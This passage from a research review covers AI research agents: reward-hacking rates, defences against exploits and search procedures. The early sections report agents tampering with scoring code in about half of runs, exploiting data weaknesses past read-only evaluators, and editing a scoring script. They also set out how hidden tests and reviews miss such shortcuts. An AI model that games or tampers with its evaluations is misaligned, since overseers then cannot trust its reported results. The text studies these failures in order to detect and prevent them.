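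The AIDE² results suggest that agents can become less prone to exploits without anyone selecting for this. Srikanth and colleagues tested successive versions of the agent on GPU programming, which had not been used to choose the rewrites. The agent tried to speed up small GPU programs and saw only how fast each ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into the training code of three neural networks to see how much of the speed-up remained. Across 38 combinations of program and network, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. An agent that engineers had developed over two years also scored 39%.

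These percentages are about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, so the final version leads the human-built agent by only three cases, which could be chance. The drop from 21 to 12 is larger, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it. The measure may also count some honest failures, since a program can be fast by itself but bring little benefit inside a larger one.

### Defences and what they miss

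Hidden tests catch solutions that work only on the data the agent could see. In BAITBENCH's two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median increase in error from the public test to the hidden one was 1.005 for runs that the judges classed as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. But hidden tests miss shortcuts that also work on the hidden data, and their answers can leak to the agent. In the first part of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study using recordings of Quran recitation, agents received error reports that included the expected answers. For the second part, the experimenters removed the answers from the reports, kept whole recordings out of the development data and scored the final solutions themselves.

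The scoring code may be among the files an agent can edit, so *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measures tampering separately from performance. According to Prasad and colleagues, it found evaluator tampering in about half of ordinary runs. Making the evaluator read-only prevents agents from rewriting the scoring code, but it doesn't prevent every shortcut. BAITBENCH used a read-only evaluator, and agents still took shortcuts in most runs because the weakness was in the data.

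It can also be hard to fully prevent an agent from altering its evaluator. The final AIDE² agent included a patch for a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. The patch was a legitimate fix, but it could have raised the agent's grade without improving its solutions.

AI4AI-Bench retrains each model from the submitted code, which prevents an agent from handing in a model that it trained on the wrong data or picked as the luckiest of many runs. Retraining does not help if the code contains stored answers or a lucky random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

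Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version of this check. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, and the agent had to write the code itself. A description that short can't carry much information about individual development examples. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the development result in all 38 cases of overfitting, but in only six of the other 64 cases.

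This check works well for familiar methods. In the experiments without pressure to overfit, a 32-token description was enough to reproduce the result in 38 of 41 cases, because it could name known components and rely on the fresh agent's general knowledge for the rest. A new method has no familiar name and might need a longer description, so the check could mistake a real invention for overfitting.

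Repeating a run with several random seeds shows how much of a gain is luck, but it may not reveal an exploit, which can raise the score with every seed. The repeated runs must also affect which solution the agent picks. The final AIDE² agent had a rule meant to avoid picking a solution because of one lucky score, but the rule's design kept it from changing the order of the candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later tests and found that it had changed none of the choices.

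Manual review can find exploits that nobody anticipated, and it reduced AIRA_2's apparent records on AIRS-Bench from 11 to 6. But it is slow, and reviewers have to decide where legitimate optimisation ends. Cole and colleagues had language models read every trial in their audit of OWE-Bench, then checked each counted finding by hand. They counted an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands made its purpose clear, because models show very different amounts of their reasoning. They excluded 11 borderline cases from the count, such as an agent that took development measurements with an edited copy of a checker, but published them with the audit so others could judge them differently.

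## Whether more search and compute lead to new methods

Agents may submit so few new methods because they try too few ideas. Researchers in a field try thousands of ideas and publish the ones that work, while an agent in a typical test has one GPU for a day or less. If agents can already invent, more attempts or a better search procedure should lead to new methods.

Extra attempts alone bring diminishing returns. If the gains from an agent's ideas follow a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better. Making 100 times as many attempts therefore increases the advantage by only about half. Extra attempts would help more if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest, as breakthroughs may be, but the agent would still have to propose those ideas. A search procedure can help by using earlier results to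 change what the agent proposes next.

### Four search procedures

The simplest procedure is greedy improvement. In Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, the agent changes the current code, runs it and checks the score on development data. The software keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. This wastes little effort, but it rejects any change that would improve the score only in combination with another.

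Tree search keeps earlier versions, so the agent can return to one and change it in a different way. AIDE, for example, alternates between improving the best version so far and repairing versions that crashed. AIRA, from Meta, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives extra weight to branches it has rarely visited.

Evolutionary search maintains a population of solutions. In each round, the software picks good ones as parents, and the model varies them or combines their strengths. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, divides its population into "islands" that develop separately, which makes it harder for one early successful solution to dominate.

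In reinforcement learning, the model generates a batch of ideas, the software tests them, and training updates the model to make the higher-scoring ideas more likely next time. The other three procedures change only the information in the model's prompt.

### Greedy search against more elaborate procedures

*FML-bench* compared six agents that all used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so differences in their scores came mainly from how they searched. Each agent ran 100 experiments on each of 18 tasks and repeated this three times. Each score is the gain over the baseline divided by the metric's full range. The last column is recalculated from the published results to exclude one of the privacy tasks.

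| Agent | Search procedure | Average, all 18 tasks | Average without one privacy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.169 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 0.157 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, no shared feedback | 0.132 | 0.140 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.139 |

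The greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, and AIRA's procedure, the most theoretically principled, came last, so a more elaborate search is not necessarily better. The rest of the ranking is less certain because it depends partly on the privacy task, where three agents scored about 0.5 and the other three almost nothing. Without that task, Autoresearch's lead over OpenEvolve shrinks from 0.041 to 0.012.

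*FML-bench* attributes the near-tie to differences between tasks in how often small changes help. Greedy search improves quickly when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when most fail, and an agent that keeps several lines of work open then has a better chance. On one task about learning from unlabelled images, the greedy agent scored 0.003 and the best tree search 0.113, but on another such task the greedy agent led 0.069 to 0.019.

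To test this explanation, the researchers built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once its score stops rising. It averaged 0.208, more than any of the six. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the lead is small and the agent was tested on the same 18 tasks that the idea came from.

An agent's final score had almost no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried (0.01) or with the cost of the model's text (−0.01). Every agent ran the same number of experiments, so the second figure doesn't rule out that a larger budget would help.

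Bhushan and colleagues also found that the choice of search procedure mattered little on Kaggle contests. Agents settled into refining their solutions early, and faster than human competitors did, under all three procedures tested. The researchers attribute this to the rest of the scaffold, such as what information the model is given about earlier solutions and which changes it can make.

### What happens to the range of ideas

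*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on two problems. The model had to improve on GRPO for teaching a small language model mathematics, and to find a way to train a small language model from scratch in less time. An automatic system turned each idea into code and ran it.

The evolutionary search began with 50 ideas on the mathematics problem and 80 on the training problem. In the next round, half of the new ideas had to combine the strengths of earlier successes, and the other half had to differ completely from earlier ideas. The share of completely different ideas then shrank each round. The table gives the best results within ten rounds.

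| Problem | Baseline | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On mathematics, the search beat the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem as an assignment by 0.6 points. This lead may be luck, because the search tried 500 ideas and the score is the highest accuracy at any point in training. The winning solution, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed two parts of GRPO, leaving a simpler, older algorithm, and tuned the settings precisely.

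The search closed 48% of the gap between the baseline and the human record when measured in minutes per training run, but only 5% when measured in training runs per hour. The human solution is still more than nine times as fast as the one the search found.

GPT-5 found better solutions when it could build on earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas independently. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept getting better with more rounds of search. All three models now have stronger successors, which might keep improving for longer.

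The models did more than tune the baseline, as between 59% and 96% of their ideas, depending on the model and problem, required code that the baseline didn't have. Requiring new code is a loose standard, since adding a textbook technique also meets it. Some ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. Si and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign that such systems could support research at the frontier, but they didn't assess how new the ideas were.

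Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of ideas. Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the results of its own ideas. On the training-time problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch used one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging saved copies of the model. After 68 rounds, 119 of the 128 ideas did. The average score rose on both problems, but the best score in each batch did not.

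This happens because the training rewards a high average score. Suppose one kind of idea always scores 0.5, while a bolder kind crashes nine times out of ten and otherwise scores 0.8. The bolder kind averages only 0.08, so reinforcement learning favours the safe kind. A researcher who can try 20 times and keep the best result should prefer the bolder kind, which has an 88% chance of reaching 0.8 at least once. In the experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model learned to reason less.

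Si and colleagues briefly tried to preserve variety, for example by penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit. Their result applies to one model and one training algorithm. Rewarding the best idea in a batch, instead of every idea that works, might have a different effect.

### A ten-week search by one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent far more time than most tests allow. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas for an unusual image classifier over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. Image transformers usually compare positions in a picture, but this classifier could compare only channels, the features that the network computes from the whole picture, so the agent could not rely on the usual methods.

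Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, a gain of 26.9 points. The first change the agent kept, adding a feedforward layer, accounts for 79.5% of this gain. Feedforward layers have been a standard part of transformers since transformers were invented. Better training settings contributed another 2.6 points, and everything else about 2.9. The network also grew from 1.7 million to 5.8 million parameters, so part of the gain may come from its size.

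After 13 experiments, progress nearly stopped. The agent kept only six of its next 29 changes, and those six gained an average of 0.17 points each. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers, allowed it to change the code more freely and asked for new mechanisms. The share of ideas that changed the code, rather than only the settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. Because all three conditions changed together, it's unclear which helped. Safdar and Saadeldin say the agent selected and adapted ideas from the literature rather than inventing them.

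The last part of the experiment used ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where eighteen ideas raised accuracy by only 0.26 points. The agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation of the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame their own greedy procedure, which kept a change only if it beat the current best and never returned to an earlier design. But the agent also became cautious after a bold idea failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

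This was a single run, so another might have gone better, and no human worked under the same conditions for comparison. But it shows that an agent can spend weeks on a problem with plenty of computing power and still make mostly small changes. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also settled on an approach too early, although the researchers had told them to explore for a minimum time.

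### An agent that rewrites its own search

If a poor search procedure is the obstacle, an agent might find a better one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with AIDE², their system for rewriting a research agent's code. AIDE² gives every version of the agent the same budget and scores each by how well its solutions do on hidden data across a set of tasks.

Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept the seven that beat every earlier version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of the agent built by engineers at Weco, the company behind AIDE. Picking the highest of many noisy grades exaggerates the gain, but the final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

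The original agent searched greedily and always built on its best solution. The final version chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious change, an aggressive rewrite or an ensemble. It usually picks one with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form chooses the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of steps so far and *n* is how often the agent has used that strategy. Suppose that after 20 steps, one strategy has averaged 0.7 over 15 attempts and another has averaged 0.5 over two. Their values are 1.33 and 2.23, so the agent tries the second, which it knows less about. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution and continues it with a different strategy, so it can leave a dead end without losing its progress.

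AIDE² improved its search by recombining known techniques, including UCB1, which was published in 2002, much as agents do on other tasks. It also shortened the agent's prompts, by a factor of about 50 on two of the benchmarks, and shorter prompts let an agent take more steps for the same money. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes produced the gains.

They also tested whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. They had the best version from the first half of the run do the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent over three runs each. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference. The experiment shows that agents can improve how they search, but not that these improvements speed up or lead to new machine-learning methods.

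### Searching for variety

Some search procedures reward variety directly. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six procedures in 3,222 scored runs on language-model training, reinforcement learning and unlearning. One was greedy, while others kept an archive of different kinds of solution, evolved separate populations or steered away from earlier ideas.

The procedures could make ideas more varied or more novel, but not both novel and effective. Raters judged no idea "Original" and only a few to have "Minor Similarity" to earlier work, and only one of those few was among the ten best by score. This result depends on how strictly the raters defined originality, but it is the most direct evidence against the claim that agents only need to explore more widely.

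Agents' ideas may be too similar even before any experiment is run. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, using five language models and five procedures. They always instructed the models to be novel, and started each idea from five related papers. A text-embedding model turned each idea into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for ideas with similar meanings.

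Agents' ideas in the same research area were on average 0.554 apart, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. Ideas from two different models were only slightly farther apart, at 0.570 on average. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, fell furthest below the distance between human papers. Agents' ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than later human papers that cited at least one of them were (0.410).

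The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because an idea built from five papers will naturally resemble all five, whereas a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else. Models may also describe different ideas in similar language, which would make the ideas look more alike than they are. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study can't show whether a wider range would have contained better ones.

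In a much larger experiment, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories carried out and wrote up 936 studies of their own in 12 weeks, sharing their code and reviewing one another's work (*A Society of AI Scientists*, preprint, November 2026). The largest group of studies was on continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*).

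The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers on the subject from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution.

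Part of this difference comes from selection, because conferences favour papers with new methods that work. The agents' studies went through no such filter, and the agents received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. In a separate comparison with ordinary human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour. Those ratings are also doubtful, because in another part of the project, all 21 text-only set-ups of language-model judges failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

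The agents built on one another's work less than their number would suggest. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less. Agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment also converged on a few ideas unless the researchers gave them different directions.

### The comparison with mathematics

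In 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A general inability to find new ideas therefore can't explain agents' results in machine learning. A computer has checked the proof of the hypothesis, but nobody yet understands it. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that mathematicians have started a joint project to produce a version people can read. Even if such a proof combines known techniques, people had not found the combination.

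Station, a multi-agent environment, has produced results in both fields. Its agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers, without a central coordinator. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports new results on five mathematical problems. They include new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and a better bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The agents also proved theorems that explain why some of their constructions work.

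In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) then gave Station the central questions of three machine-learning papers, such as whether a game-playing network makes internal plans. They withheld the findings and turned off web access. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 14.4% to 20.6% for two other research systems given the same total time for experiments.

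The way the search was organised made a large difference. Du and Chung added a supervisor agent that kept the others to their chosen directions, and regular pauses in which agents reconsidered the value of their work. Without these additions, the share of findings recovered on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This supports the view that agents can do more than their usual scaffolds allow.

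But the study tested whether agents could find out how existing networks behave, not whether they could invent better training methods. The planning paper also dates from 2025, so the models may have been trained on it, although the other systems used some of the same models and recovered at most 19.2% of its findings. Station scored lowest, 41.9%, on the one question that required agents to train their own networks. The agents often tried to improve the networks' performance instead of explaining how the networks worked.

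Several differences between the two fields could explain why AI has found more new results in mathematics. Some direct evidence supports the first three differences below, but it is conjecture that they contribute to this gap.

A computer can often check a proof or a construction quickly, but testing each idea on Si and colleagues' training-time problem took 25 minutes on eight GPUs. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the median experiment took about two and a half hours. With the same resources, an agent can therefore test far fewer ideas in machine learning than in mathematics.

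The same training code gives different scores from run to run, whereas a checked proof stays correct. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a new method improves the average by 0.2. A researcher would need about 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At two and a half hours per run, this one comparison would take about 500 hours. A greedy search that runs each version once will often reject good ideas and keep useless ones.

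A training method may work only on one dataset or at one size. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, a technique that blends pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. A real improvement in a small experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent has found a generally better method.

A more speculative explanation is that agents can make progress in machine learning without a new idea, because tuning and ensembling usually raise the score. Partial progress is rarely rewarded in this way for an open conjecture, where a proof with a gap doesn't count. But some of the problems Station solved also have a score that agents can improve gradually, so this can't fully explain the difference.

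Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, so training may have made models better at mathematics than at machine-learning research. None of these studies tests this explanation.

Tang and Yang's agents ran no experiments, so costly and noisy experiments can't explain why their ideas were so similar. The agents' ideas were less varied than human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. This exception fits the view that models think more flexibly about mathematics, but one exception in 12 could be chance. Human papers in mathematics may also resemble one another more than those in other fields.

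Some of the apparent difference between machine learning and mathematics may also come from comparing older models with newer ones. Most of the machine-learning experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while the most striking mathematical results date from late 2026.
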